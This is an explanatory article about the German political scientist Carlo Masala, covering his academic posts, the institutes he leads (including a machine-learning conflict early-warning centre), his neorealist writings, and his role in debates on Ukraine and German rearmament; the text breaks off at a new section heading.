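# Carlo Masala: academic career, books and role in German security debate

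## Education, academic posts and institutes

Carlo Masala is a German political scientist who holds a chair at the Universität der Bundeswehr München, one of two universities where German officers study for civilian degrees. He became one of the country's best-known commentators on the war in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the invasion a *Zeitenwende*, or "turning point", and Germans have since used the word for the change in defence policy that followed.

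### From Cologne to Rome

The fullest account of Masala's early career is the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's CV, *Prof. Dr. Carlo Masala*. He was born in Cologne on 27 March 1968 and studied political science, German and Romance philology at the universities of Cologne and Bonn from 1988 to 1992. He then joined a research institute for political science and European affairs at the University of Cologne, where he received his doctorate in 1996 with a thesis on relations between Germany and Italy from 1963 to 1969.

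In 1998 the institute gave him a permanent post as *Akademischer Rat*, a civil-service rank for academics below the level of professor. In December 2002 he completed his habilitation, the German postdoctoral qualification that gives the right to teach a subject at university and traditionally leads to a chair. His first professorship was a temporary post in the summer of 2003 at the political science institute of LMU Munich, which is not the university where he now teaches.

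Early in 2004 he moved to Rome to work in the research division of the NATO Defense College, NATO's school and research centre for senior officers and officials. The division studies questions that matter to the alliance. At the time it published numbered research papers, and Masala contributed to at least two in 2005.

He published the first with François Géré in April of that year, according to the NATO Defense College. It dealt with the NATO Response Force and the European Union's Battle Groups, two quick-reaction forces that were then new, and whether they would compete with or complement each other. Competition was a practical worry because the two organisations had largely the same members and therefore drew on the same soldiers. The second, with Laure Borgomano-Loup and Peter Faber, came out in June. According to the NATO Defense College, it dealt with the future of the Mediterranean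 Dialogue and the Istanbul Cooperation Initiative, NATO's partnership programmes for countries around the Mediterranean and in the Gulf. The wider Mediterranean stayed on his list of research interests after he left Rome.

Biographies give different titles for his post there. The Estonian think tank ICDS's March 2025 profile, *Carlo Masala*, lists him as "Assistant Director of Research" in 2006–07. *Carlo Antonio Masala*, a biography by the arts organisation Urbane Künste Ruhr, lists him as "Deputy Director" from 2006, which sounds as if he was second in command of the whole college. But the German CVs from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung and the Bundesbank, both titled *Prof. Dr. Carlo Masala*, say he started as a research advisor and became deputy director of the research division in 2006. That makes "deputy director of the research division" the better-supported title, and "assistant director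 of research" is probably a looser name for the same job.

### The Munich chair

The Universität der Bundeswehr München offered Masala its professorship of International Politics in March 2007. He took it up on 1 July and has stayed there since. In 2016 the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt offered him a chair, which he declined. He has also held guest professorships and done research stays in the United States (Ann Arbor, Chicago, Washington and Monterey), Britain, Slovakia, Italy and Cyprus.

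Sources also differ on the name of the chair. The Bundesbank's CV still has "International Politics", as do several biographies written for festivals and other events. But the university's own research centre on risk and security lists him under "Professur für Sicherheits- und Verteidigungspolitik" (Security and Defence Policy) in Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Prof. Dr. Carlo Antonio Masala*. ICDS was using a close English equivalent by March 2025. The university's usage should decide the matter, so he accepted a chair of International Politics and now holds one of Security and Defence Policy. No source reports a second appointment, so the chair was most likely renamed.

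Masala has gathered three institutions around his university chair. They do research for the German state or train its staff, and their methods differ considerably.

### Advice and intelligence studies

Masala directs the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight, which advises the policy department of the Federal Ministry of Defence. It also runs workshops and is building a network of German and foreign partners for one of that department's divisions. Frank Sauer heads the institute's research, Elvira Rosert its work on strategy, and Konstantinos Tsetsos its work on foresight, the systematic study of how things might develop.

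The Metis Institute writes its studies chiefly for practitioners, though anyone can download them for free. *Zeitenwende* (2022) examines what the Russian invasion meant for German policy. Like the rest of the series, it draws on scholarly literature, press articles and interviews with experts and policymakers, and carries a notice that the views are the authors' own, not those of the ministry, the armed forces or the university. The studies omit their references, which readers have to request by email. This suits busy officials but makes the work harder for other scholars to check.

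The second body is the Center for Intelligence and Security Studies (CISS), which works on intelligence, wargaming, the protection of businesses and the early detection of crises with AI. Its *About Us* page gives September 2017 as the founding date, but a press release from the Universität der Bundeswehr München gives 2018. According to the release, the Federal Chancellery and the Interior Ministry set up a sister centre in Berlin in early 2019. Masala has been a director of CISS since January 2024. CISS lists Jan-Hendrik Dietrich, of the federal government's university for public administration, as the other director.

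The two men also direct the master's programme in Intelligence and Security Studies, which their universities launched together in 2019. According to the university's page on the degree, *Master of Intelligence and Security Studies (MISS)*, it is open only to staff of the federal and state intelligence services, soldiers and civilians of the armed forces (especially from military intelligence), and officials who work on security policy or help parliament oversee the services. In July 2019, Germany's international broadcaster, DW, met one of the first students, who could not give her surname and had just come from a top-secret politics lecture.

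The full-time course takes two years. Six months of preparation, mainly for soldiers new to intelligence, cover the basics of the field, human rights and digitalisation. Students then take a module on theory and methods, followed by two three-month core phases on topics such as how the services gather intelligence and how it reaches political decisions. They finish with three months of specialisation and a thesis. The Universität der Bundeswehr München's *Modulhandbuch des Studiengangs Intelligence and Security Studies* (2025) lists five current specialisations. Cyber defence leads to a Master of Science, and the other four lead to a Master of Arts: intelligence and public security, counterterrorism, regional security and intelligence cooperation.

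One stated aim of the programme is independent research on intelligence, a field that German-speaking universities had hardly studied. However, the research depends on close ties to the intelligence services it examines. The presidents of the three federal services sit on the programme's advisory board, along with outside academics including the historian Sönke Neitzel and the political scientist Nicole Deitelhoff. A law professor from Bonn chairs the board.

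### Forecasting conflict

Masala also heads the Center for Crisis Early Warning, which the defence and foreign ministries fund. It does quantitative research on conflict and helps the two ministries assess where crises may be coming. In a 2022 interview with the defence ministry, which the university reported in *Only a sound data basis provides good forecasts* (2022), Masala explained that the centre looks for ways to evaluate information automatically so that it can pick up early signs of developments that could escalate. He said it does not set out to predict wars.

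The centre's main tool is machine learning. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) explain the general procedure in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*. Researchers collect data on factors that might be associated with violence, such as wealth, population, the political system, geography, climate and earlier fighting. The model learns from past cases how these factors matter, without the researchers specifying this in advance. The researchers then test how well it predicts a period they have held back, usually the most recent.

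In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and tried to forecast how many people would die in each square each month in armed conflicts involving a state. In an average month, fewer than 0.4% of the squares have any such deaths, so a model that always predicted zero would be right more than 99.6% of the time but would be useless.

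They split the task between two models. The first estimates the probability that anyone dies. It is either a random forest, which combines many decision trees grown on different samples of the data, or XGBoost, which grows trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The second model is trained only on cases with deaths and estimates how many there will be. The split makes sense because the factors that start violence may differ from those that make it deadlier, and because recording an event involves different biases from counting its dead.

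The models forecast a range of possible death tolls with their probabilities, because a single number would hide the difference between a place where a few deaths are nearly certain and a place with a small chance of a massacre. The team trained a separate model for each lead time from three to fourteen months, because the data arrive about three months late. To discourage models that merely memorise past data, the team scored each candidate by its average result on unseen data minus half the gap between that result and its result on the training data.

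In tests on the years 2018 to 2023, the models beat simple benchmarks built from the history of conflict on three different measures, with very few exceptions, but the margins were tiny. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that the many zeros in the data squeeze the scores together, and in a simulation they ran, differences of that size reflected sizeable gains in accuracy. In a second check, which is easier to interpret, they ranked the methods country by country. Their models did worse than the benchmarks where there was no violence and clearly better where there was some, which matters more to a ministry that wants warnings.

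A more serious limit is that the models' predictions depend mostly on past violence. Mittermaier and Gottwick tested this by using data from 2012 to 2019 to forecast clashes between communities in West Africa in 2020. Adding data on either the environment or governance improved a basic model that used only population density and night-time lights, but neither made any real difference once the model included earlier conflict. Such models are therefore good at identifying places where fighting is likely to continue or return, but poor at predicting new wars, which governments would most like to know about in advance. Mittermaier and Gottwick advise readers to treat the forecasts as risk assessments.

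The centre has tried to broaden the evidence it uses. In *Introducing an Interpretable Deep Learning Approach to Domain-Specific Dictionary Creation*, Häffner, Hofer and colleagues used deep learning to build specialised word lists for predicting conflict from text, aiming to keep the method understandable. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) worked on indicators from satellite images for the centre's models in 2022 and 2023, and describes the project in *Anticipation of Conflicts using information from Satellites*. The centre and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research built a public index for the Foreign Office that maps, region by region, where climate and conflict risks coincide. The university presented it in *CCEW co-develops the Climate-Conflict-Vulnerability Index* (2024).

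Foresight of the kind that Metis practises relies instead on people imagining how a situation might unfold. According to the Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium Report 2024* (2024), forecasting models suffer from poor data and results that are hard to explain, while foresight is hard to replicate. At that symposium, small groups of officials and researchers tried to combine the two approaches on Kosovo, India and the Central African Republic. They liked the idea but found hardly any worked-out methods for it. A year later, at a symposium held jointly with the Foreign Office, speakers said that models can improve decisions but cannot replace human judgment, according to the Center's *Symposium Report 2025* (2025).

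Masala is not an author of any of these forecasting papers, and the death-toll model does not cover Europe. His own warnings about Russia are a form of foresight. His 2025 book on the subject is a scenario that describes one possible future in detail and is not based on a statistical forecast.

### Advisory posts and honours

Masala sits on the scientific advisory board of the Federal Academy for Security Policy in Berlin, where the early-warning centre held its *CCEW Symposium 2026* in October. He also served as a permanent expert on the Bundestag's commission of inquiry into Germany's mission in Afghanistan, which included both members of parliament and outside specialists.

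He has co-edited the academic journals *Zeitschrift für Politik*, *Zeitschrift für Internationale Beziehungen* and *Zeitschrift für Strategische Analysen*. Some biographies list the last under its other name, *SIRIUS*.

The International Literature Festival Berlin's 2025 biography, *Carlo Masala*, lists him as a full member of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities, a board member of the Hermann Ehlers Foundation and a member of the research ministry's advisory board for the 2024 Science Year. In 2023 the Göttingen Academy of Sciences and Humanities awarded him its Lichtenberg Medal in Gold, and his university gave him the Rohde Prize for his scholarly work and for explaining research to the public. He had been explaining research to the public since 2018 as a host of the security podcast *Sicherheitshalber*.

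## Neorealism and the critique of Western illusions

Masala made his name among German political scientists as a neorealist before he became known to television audiences. The American scholar Kenneth Waltz set out neorealism in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) to explain why wars recur in every age, regardless of who governs the states involved. The theory has few followers in Germany. Driedger finds in *Realismus als Theorie und Heuristik* that realism is under-represented in German research by international standards, and in 2011 Masala could name only one colleague who worked openly with neorealist assumptions.

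### Waltz's theory

Waltz begins with the absence of any authority above states, which scholars call anarchy, meaning a lack of government rather than chaos. An invaded state has no equivalent of the police that is bound to come to its aid. Each state therefore has to provide for its own security, and because it cannot know what other states intend, it has to allow for the worst. Waltz thought this would hold even in a world of only liberal democracies, since they too would have nobody to enforce their agreements.

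He then assumes that states want at least to survive. They may also want wealth or prestige, but they must survive to pursue either. In *Are the boys back in town?*, Masala (2014) uses the philosopher John Rawls's term "lexical priority" to explain that survival comes before every other goal, and that states turn to the rest when they feel safe enough.

All states face these conditions, so they differ in how much power they have. Waltz argued that a world with a few much stronger states is safer than one of many roughly equal states, even if each of the equals could defend itself. In his view, a shock in one place spreads everywhere among many equals, while a few much stronger states can contain it.

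If one great power pulls far ahead, however, the others cannot be sure that it will leave them alone, so they balance against it by arming or forming alliances. A balance can emerge even if no state wants one. Waltz described this as a tendency and did not claim to predict which states would balance, when or how. He insisted that his theory was one of international politics, not foreign policy. That limit matters when people use neorealism to explain a particular war.

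Older realists such as Hans Morgenthau also saw politics as a struggle for power, but they traced it largely to human nature, while Waltz traced it to the structure of the system. In the 2014 essay, Masala lists what realists have in common: people act in groups, they mostly follow their own interests, and the possible use of force underlies all politics. He leaves out claims about structure because only some realists make them.

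Liberal institutionalists accept that no world government exists but think that organisations and shared rules can make cooperation last. Realists, according to E-International Relations, regard institutions as means by which states pursue their goals, which implies that states will drop them when they stop being useful. In everyday language, a "realist" is someone who faces facts, and such a person need not accept realist theory. Masala sometimes uses the word in both senses at once, which can make a disputed theory sound like common sense.

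Masala's book *Kenneth N. Waltz*, first published in 2005, introduces neorealism and discusses its critics. His bibliography dates the fully revised and expanded second edition to 2014, though some listings give 2013. The book explains balancing as a result of the pressure the international system puts on states, and the second edition discusses the moral side of realism at some length. Masala and Frank Sauer, his colleague at the Metis Institute, edited the *Handbuch Internationale Beziehungen*, a reference work on international relations. Masala wrote its chapter on realism, which he treats as a family of partly competing theories.

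### Why neorealists oppose most wars

Masala made his most original contribution to the theory in *Warum (Neo-)Realisten (meistens) keinen Krieg mögen* ("Why (Neo-)Realists (Usually) Don't Like Wars", 2011). Most neorealists opposed the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq and the intervention in Libya, though critics often call them warmongers. Neorealists say they use their theory only to explain what states do, not to judge it morally. Masala doubts this because neorealists mostly agree about wars. If their political views had nothing to do with their theory, he argues, they should disagree as much as other people do.

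He also finds it odd that neorealists keep joining public debate when they tend to think it hardly affects foreign policy. In 2002, several of them paid for a newspaper advertisement against invading Iraq, and two years later some founded a pressure group against "an American empire".

He attributes this to a hidden moral core in neorealism, which he reconstructs mainly from Waltz. Nobody can define justice objectively, so powerful states can use the word to disguise their interests. Wars for justice are especially dangerous because they have no natural end. Waltz expected world government to lead to a worldwide civil war, so the best protection against a major war is a balance among great powers. A state without rivals will lose its moderation, force its own idea of justice on others and provoke resistance. Great powers should therefore restrain themselves. Masala notes that Waltz moves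 from explaining why balances form to recommending them, apparently without noticing.

Afghanistan is his test case. Some neorealists welcomed the invasion of 2001 as an answer to the attacks of 11 September, but after the Iraq war they agreed that the mission had drifted beyond its purpose. Masala finds four reasons for this:

- Afghanistan no longer threatened the United States, because al-Qaeda had moved to Pakistan and Yemen.
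- A long foreign presence stirred up nationalist resistance and encouraged other powers to combine against Washington.
- The West preached democracy while backing a corrupt government, which cost it credibility in the Muslim world.
- Exporting democracy by force to a country with no experience of it was likely to discredit the idea itself.

The case was even weaker for Germany, since neorealists thought it had no interests of its own there and had joined out of solidarity with the United States.

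The argument about Afghanistan has held up better than the argument about theory. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, and the state the West had built collapsed within days. The record on terrorism is mixed. The Harvard realist Stephen Walt thought the Taliban were unlikely to shelter al-Qaeda again, but al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, was living in Kabul when an American drone killed him in 2022. The strike was consistent, however, with Mearsheimer's claim that drones would be enough if the terrorists came back.

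Masala has less support for inferring a hidden moral core. Scholars who share a theory often make the same forecast, and anyone who expects a war to fail can oppose it on ordinary moral grounds. He also applies the neorealist label too broadly, since some of the writers he cites for the neorealist view, such as the journalist Glenn Greenwald, are not neorealists.

### *Weltunordnung*

Masala brought the same scepticism to general readers in *Weltunordnung* ("World Disorder", 2016). He criticised German political scientists for withdrawing into academia and wanted to explain research to the public. His two main theses are that the West tried and failed to remake the world in its own image after 1990, and that the resulting disorder is a lasting condition to which governments have to adapt.

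The publisher's summary in the 2022 e-book of *Weltunordnung* lists three illusions: that globalisation spreads democracy by itself, that law increasingly governs relations between states, and that military intervention can export democracy and stability. The book itself includes a fourth, faith in institutions.

Masala's most detailed criticism is of Western efforts to spread democracy. Western governments believed that democracies do not fight each other, so more democracies would mean more peace. They tied loans from the International Monetary Fund to reforms and paid for civil society groups abroad. But authoritarian governments could brand those groups as foreign agents, and many states reformed only on paper to get the money. Those states gained an alternative when China began offering loans without political conditions. Masala cites an estimate that China gave about $75 billion in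 development aid between 2000 and 2011, not far behind the $90 billion from the United States.

He also accuses the West of double standards. When the first round of Algeria's 1991 election pointed to an Islamist victory, the government annulled the result. France supported the government in the civil war that followed, which killed between 60,000 and 150,000 people, and other Western states quietly went along. Masala argues that people under authoritarian rule could conclude that the West respected elections only when it liked the winner.

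Masala bases his critique of intervention on Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. In *Die Welt in Unordnung*, a 2018 interview with the Hanns Seidel Foundation journal *Politische Studien*, he said that many places where the West had intervened were more chaotic than before. This is a fair description, but comparing before and after cannot show what would have happened without intervention. Syria, for example, fell apart without a Western invasion to topple its government.

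Masala argues that under anarchy nobody automatically punishes states that break international law, so powerful states follow it only while it suits them. He treats law and institutions as secondary in explaining world politics and recommends shifting coalitions that deal with one problem at a time. He also argues that governments must negotiate with dictators they despise. He describes great powers as struggling for regional and eventually global dominance, a view closer to Mearsheimer's than to that of Waltz, who expected prudent states to stop once they felt secure.

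In *Die Welt in Unordnung* (Politische Studien, 2017), Manfred Gross recommended the book but found no acknowledgement in it of what Western democracies had achieved. Their peace, freedom and prosperity help explain why they wanted to spread their model. Gross could have added that Poland and the Baltic states became democracies under heavy Western influence, so the record since 1990 does not consist only of failures. Masala's argument is strongest where outsiders tried to change governments that did not want to change.

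The second edition of *Weltunordnung* (2018) was revised and expanded but kept the original subtitle, "The Global Crises and the Failure of the West". The third edition (2022) changed "failure" to "illusions" and replaced the cover's scene from Afghanistan with a Russian howitzer at the Ukrainian border. Masala added a closing chapter of about twenty pages, "Zeitenwende: Towards a New Order?", which reopened a question his second thesis had settled. He left the introduction almost unchanged and kept its assurance that a major nuclear war between great powers can be ruled out for the foreseeable future.

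Rightsdesk's listing *World Disorder* (2022), which advertises the book to foreign publishers, claims that events have confirmed its central argument. The defeat in Afghanistan supports that argument. Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that war between states has returned to Europe, but not that Western policy caused its return. Masala wrote about the causes of war again, for general readers, in *Warum die Welt keinen Frieden findet* (2024), "Why the World Finds No Peace", whose title is the question Waltz had tried to answer.

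### Mearsheimer and the war in Ukraine

John Mearsheimer, a neorealist at the University of Chicago, thinks the West provoked the war in Ukraine. In an interview that Pepinsky (2022) quotes in *Here's Why Mearsheimer's Realist Take is So Exasperating*, he says the trouble began at the Bucharest summit in April 2008, when NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members. Russia called this an existential threat, and the West kept drawing Ukraine closer. Mearsheimer later told the New Statesman (2023) that Russia had fought a "preventive war", attacking to remove a danger before it could grow.

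Masala once explained Russia's annexation of Crimea in a very similar way. In the 2014 essay he blamed NATO enlargement, EU enlargement and Western democracy promotion, which together had made the elite in Moscow fear encirclement and a loss of autonomy. Four years later, in the interview with Politische Studien, he called Russia's behaviour largely a reaction to Western attempts to spread democracy and free markets. He added that spheres of influence around great powers would help stabilise the world, however cynical that might sound.

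Even then, Masala differed from Mearsheimer. Mearsheimer called his 2014 article "Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault", while Masala explicitly set aside the political and legal judgment of what Russia had done. Masala also defined survival as the survival of a regime, not just of a state. This definition brings domestic politics into the explanation, because a successful democracy in Ukraine could endanger Putin's rule without endangering Russia. The New Statesman article faults Mearsheimer for not understanding domestic politics in either country.

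Since February 2022 the two men have drawn opposite conclusions, and Masala has argued for military aid to Ukraine and German rearmament. Neorealism can support his position, because if states balance against a dangerous power, Russia's neighbours have good reason to join NATO and Europeans have good reason to arm. Waltz's warning that a strong state stays moderate only when others hold it in check applies to Russia in Eastern Europe as well as to the United States globally.

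But the theory alone does not support his conclusion. He also has to assume that Russia wants more than a neutral Ukraine, because otherwise a concession might end the war with fewer losses. Neorealists hold that nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, so the evidence for this assumption has to come from Russian politics and history. He must also judge that the risk of escalation is tolerable. And if he thinks Ukrainians should be free to choose their own alliances, that is a moral premise that is not part of Waltz's theory.

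Mearsheimer needs extra premises just as much. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out that he mixes general claims about great powers with claims about geography, nationalism and Ukraine's internal divisions. He must also show that Moscow had reason to think Ukraine was close to joining NATO. According to EUIdeas' *In praise of reality, not realism*, France and Germany strongly opposed the American push in 2008, and Ukraine never received a Membership Action Plan, the usual preparation for joining. Mearsheimer admits that the full-scale invasion surprised him, although he says it should have surprised nobody.

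The National Interest's *Realism and Foreign Policy Strategies* argues that neorealist premises cannot yield one strategy for all great powers. On this reading, Masala changed his advice in 2022 without abandoning neorealism. Recommending spheres of influence for great powers is hard to reconcile with arming Ukraine to keep it out of Russia's. But he already doubted in 2018 that NATO would respond with everything it had to an attack on the Baltic states, and that doubt became the premise of his later Narva scenario.

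### Schlichte's objection

In *Das Elend der Geopolitik*, Klaus Schlichte (2026), a professor of international relations in Bremen, attacks the style of thinking to which neorealism belongs. His main target is geopolitics, the habit of dividing the world into zones that great powers contest, which he calls the simplest way to think about international politics. He argues that realism shares its basic mistakes, because realists treat the state as a person with a single will and mistake the conditions of one historical period for permanent laws. In his view, they also help create the danger they describe, because governments that expect hostility arm themselves and so frighten their neighbours.

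Schlichte names Masala once in his introduction, on a narrower point. He cites a page of *Weltunordnung* for the view that international law is a "dogma" to discard, and replies that peace between states is impossible without it. He therefore makes the charge of oversimplifying against a school of thought, and it fits Masala only in part. *Weltunordnung* deals at length with collapsing states, terrorism, migration and digital technology, and in 2014 Masala defended scholars who combine realist ideas with those of other theories.

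Waltz himself answered that a theory has to simplify, and that the test is whether it explains a lot with a few factors. On law, realists can point to Ukraine. In 1994 it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise twenty years later, and no court or international organisation could make it withdraw. Schlichte could reply that one broken promise does not refute law in general, and he mentions periods in which legal relations did allow states to settle conflicts without force. Still, a state that trusts in the law when its neighbour does not may have no chance to correct its mistake.

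His point about self-fulfilling fears is harder for Masala to dismiss. In the 2011 article, Masala argued that neorealists speak up in public because political leaders have some freedom to choose and scholars can influence them. Scholars with that influence can persuade governments to see enemies as well as to avoid foolish wars.

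## Ukraine commentary and Germany's readiness to defend itself

### From podcast to talk shows

Masala first reached the wider public through *Sicherheitshalber* (roughly "to be on the safe side"), a podcast for people who already cared about defence. He started it in 2018 with Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, Thomas Wiegold, a journalist who runs a blog about the Bundeswehr, and his colleague Frank Sauer. Their long conversations give them time to explain how an alliance plans or what a weapon can do. When Russia invaded Ukraine, broadcasters needed people who could explain such things, and Masala had been doing so on the podcast for more than three years.

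Welsch (2023), in *Russlands Aggression gegenüber der Ukraine in den deutschen Talkshows 2013–2023*, counted the guests of talk shows about the conflict in Ukraine on the public channels ARD, ZDF and Phoenix. The channels broadcast 106 such shows from 2013 to the end of 2021, and 235 in 2022 alone. Before the invasion, the most frequent guests were Alexander Rahr, a lobbyist who advised Gazprom, Dmitri Tultschinski, who ran the German office of a Russian state news agency, and Harald Kujat, a former head of the Bundeswehr. Welsch considers all three clearly pro-Russian. The shows rarely invited such guests after the invasion, while the combined share of academics and military experts rose from 20% to 30%.

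Masala was one of the new guests. In the first year of the full-scale war he was the fourth most frequent guest, behind three politicians, and the most frequent among academics and experts, just ahead of Claudia Major of the research institute SWP. He appeared about 15 times in 242 programmes, little more than 1% of all invitations. Welsch did not count one-to-one interviews or news programmes, so viewers saw Masala more often than these figures suggest.

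One unsourced online tally lists 40 appearances by Masala on the talk show *Markus Lanz* and 18 on *Maischberger* between 2022 and 2026. Together, that is about one a month, close to the rate Welsch found for the first year. If Masala is on television almost every week, as some accounts say, most of those appearances must be on other programmes. Over a longer period, other guests have appeared far more often than the security experts. According to osna.fm's *Lauterbach*, Der Spiegel counted guests on several big talk shows since 2015, and the former health minister Karl Lauterbach came first with 119 appearances. The rest of the top five were also politicians or journalists.

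*Top of the Table 2025* (2025), a list from Table.Media, which publishes briefings for professionals, called Masala one of the best and most influential commentators on German security policy. He described the university as his main job on Katja Diehl's podcast SheDrivesMobility (2024).

### Criticism of the talk-show experts

The sociologist Harald Welzer and the philosopher Richard David Precht argued in *Die vierte Gewalt* (2022) that Germany's leading media had unanimously pushed for arms deliveries although the public was divided. They criticized the media as a whole, but their criticism also applies to talk shows if most of the invited experts want to arm Ukraine.

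Welsch's study can be read as a reply, though he did not write it as one. He argues that the new experts had worked on security for years and made the debates calmer and more useful. He adds that the programmes also invited opponents of military aid, such as the Social Democrat Ralf Stegner, the retired general Erich Vad and the political scientist Johannes Varwick. Welsch writes that none of them reached the top twenty, but his chart puts Stegner seventh. Correcting the mistake helps his case, since it means at least one prominent critic was on television nearly as often as the leading experts.

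Welsch is not neutral, however. He is a documentary film-maker who has worked with the Ukrainian writer Serhiy Zhadan, and he calls the renewed invitations to politicians such as Sahra Wagenknecht a fatal step backwards. He also counted guests without analysing what they said, because the programmes since the invasion came to about 19,500 minutes. His figures therefore cannot show whether viewers got a fair picture of the choices.

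Masala's independence is a separate concern, because he works for a university of the armed forces and his Metis Institute advises the defence ministry. The German constitution protects academic freedom, and these ties have not stopped him from publicly attacking the defence minister's purchases. They may still affect which questions he asks, since someone who teaches officers is probably more inclined to ask how Germany should strengthen the Bundeswehr than whether it should.

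Welsch reports that in the first year most of the experts thought Russia was unlikely to use nuclear weapons, and that security experts saw little chance of peace talks in the near future. Both judgements held up in the period he studied. Russia and Ukraine broke off their first talks in spring 2022, and when they met again in Istanbul in May 2025 they agreed to exchange prisoners but not to stop fighting. Masala's assurance about nuclear war in *Weltunordnung* has also held so far.

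These successes are weaker evidence of good judgement than they look. People who call a rare disaster unlikely are nearly always right, even if they badly underrate the risk. The doubts about talks may also have been partly self-fulfilling, since a government that thinks negotiation is hopeless has little reason to try it.

### *Bedingt abwehrbereit*

Masala turned from the war to Germany itself in *Bedingt abwehrbereit* ("Conditionally Ready to Defend Itself", 2023), a conversation of about 200 pages with Sebastian Ullrich and Matthias Hansl. He took the title from an October 1962 article in Der Spiegel about a NATO exercise that simulated a Soviet attack, after which NATO gave the Bundeswehr its lowest grade for readiness. The police occupied the magazine's offices and arrested its publisher, and Franz Josef Strauss lost his post as defence minister over the affair.

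The allusion fits the book well, because the 1962 article was also about civilians. In the exercise, the health system collapsed first because it lacked doctors and medicines. The food supply failed too, and the authorities could not direct the flow of refugees.

Masala makes a similar point about Germany today. According to the library entry of Instytut Zachodni, a Polish research institute, he argues that Germans had got used to a globalised world that seemed to become safer all the time, and that the Russian attack ended that world. He sees readiness as a task for the whole society, not just the army, especially at a time of disinformation, cyberwar and vulnerable civilian infrastructure.

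Infrastructure belongs in the definition because NATO troops heading east in a crisis would have to cross Germany by road and rail. In October 2022, saboteurs cut two communication cables of the German railways, and trains across much of northern Germany stopped for about three hours. Even a fully equipped brigade would have been stuck. Disinformation matters because an attacker does not have to defeat an army if voters no longer want their government to use it.

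Such a broad definition of defence, covering hospitals, power stations and public opinion, makes it hard to say when a country is ready or what it should pay for first. Finland has practical answers to this problem. It has long required owners of large buildings to provide shelters, which now have room for most of the population, and the state keeps emergency stocks. Germany could check duties like these one by one, which is much easier than checking a general "readiness of society".

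In early 2025, while the parties in Berlin were still forming a government, Masala named some conditions for rearmament. In Bluewin's *Europe is like the 49-year-old who still lives with his parents*, he called for "sustainable financing of the armed forces", a solution to their personnel problems and a "mental change in Germany". He wanted politicians to explain to the public why the country had to change course, and warned that this would be difficult without public support. He said there was no time for tactical games.

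In March 2025 Germany's parliament changed the constitution so that most defence spending no longer counts towards the limit on government borrowing. DW's *Germany's Bundeswehr goes on military spending spree* (2026) put the sum available for 2026 at more than €108 billion, some of it borrowed. Whether this is sustainable depends on how long Germany is willing to borrow for its army, because taxes or cuts elsewhere will eventually have to cover the interest.

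Adding personnel has been harder. At the end of 2024 the Bundeswehr had about 181,000 soldiers, slightly fewer than before the invasion. Since January 2026 a new law has required 18-year-old men to answer a questionnaire about military service, but service remains voluntary for now. School pupils demonstrated in many cities on the day parliament passed the law.

The change in attitudes is the least certain. In a Forsa poll of August 2025, only 38% of Germans said they would definitely or probably take up arms if someone attacked their country. The question sets a high bar, since most people would have other jobs in a war, and Masala's definition of readiness includes those jobs. Still, the result suggests that Germans have accepted the cost of rearmament more easily than the idea of taking part in it.

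### The debate with Max Mutschler

In July 2026, Masala defended his case for rearmament against Max Mutschler, an arms expert at the peace research institute BICC in Bonn, in a joint interview with the left-leaning newspaper *taz*. Reinecke (2026) and his colleague Cem-Odos Güler began the interview, *Streitgespräch über Aufrüstung*, by asking whether Germany had to rearm.

Masala argued that governments had criminally neglected the Bundeswehr for thirty years and that it lacked weapons Germany was supposed to buy under NATO's joint planning. The allies agree on what forces the alliance needs and divide the task of providing them, so a missing German tank battalion leaves a gap in a plan that other countries rely on.

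Mutschler denied that the Bundeswehr had been underfunded. He said it had received a lot of money but used it inefficiently. He added that French and German military spending were about the same after subtracting the cost of France's nuclear weapons, and that the French army was not badly equipped. Masala replied that France and Britain had underfunded their forces too, and that some German tank brigades did not have enough tanks.

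NATO's spending figures mostly support Mutschler. Germany spent about €35 billion on defence in 2014 and France about €39 billion, but by 2019 Germany was spending slightly more. Since France spends roughly a tenth of its defence budget on nuclear weapons, Germany had about as much as France for conventional forces in 2014 and more in 2019.

Masala and Mutschler can both be right if the Bundeswehr spent its money badly, because Masala is talking about what the brigades have and Mutschler about what parliament paid for. Another weakness of the French comparison is that France shaped its army largely for overseas missions, such as the one in Mali, and has only about 200 main battle tanks. An army can be well equipped for such missions and still be unprepared for a long land war in Eastern Europe.

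The disagreement matters for policy because the new budgets should fix the Bundeswehr if it mainly lacked money, but if it mainly wasted money, they will produce more waste until the government changes how it buys. The second explanation deserves more weight than Masala gave it in this exchange, and his own criticism of the ministry a few weeks later comes close to it. But better management alone would not have filled the gaps quickly. Germany spent only about 1.2% of its economic output on defence in 2014, far below NATO's 2% guideline, and the army had been shrinking since the end of the Cold War.

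Masala said Germany had to *aufrüsten* (rearm), then corrected himself with "or better: *ausrüsten*" (equip). The second word sounds more modest, and it describes a task that is finished once every tank brigade has its tanks. The interview also dealt with whether Europe should become stronger than Russia, an aim with no such end point because Russia can respond by arming too.

How much Europe needs also depends on how one measures Russia's military strength. At market exchange rates, European countries together have larger defence budgets than Russia, as sceptics often point out, but soldiers and shells cost much less in Russia. The International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated in early 2025 that Russian military spending, adjusted for this, was slightly higher than that of all other European countries combined. Budgets are also a poor guide to how well thirty governments would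 fight together. Mutschler's side knows these arguments well. Greenpeace's *Gut gerüstet?*, a study that lists him as a contact, covers the arguments of rearmament's supporters in one chapter and those of the sceptics in another before assessing who is right.

According to Table.Media's *The arms industry has never been seen as grubby* (2026), Mutschler wants to curb high defence spending through measures such as arms control, but he also wants governments to consider providing new weapons systems to the Baltic states. Arms control is difficult with Russia, which withdrew in 2023 from the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe and suspended its part in the last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Mutschler's side can answer that the Cold War agreements were also made between enemies. But Moscow signed those when it faced a strong alliance, which fits Masala's position better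 than a policy of spending less first.

### Buying for which war?

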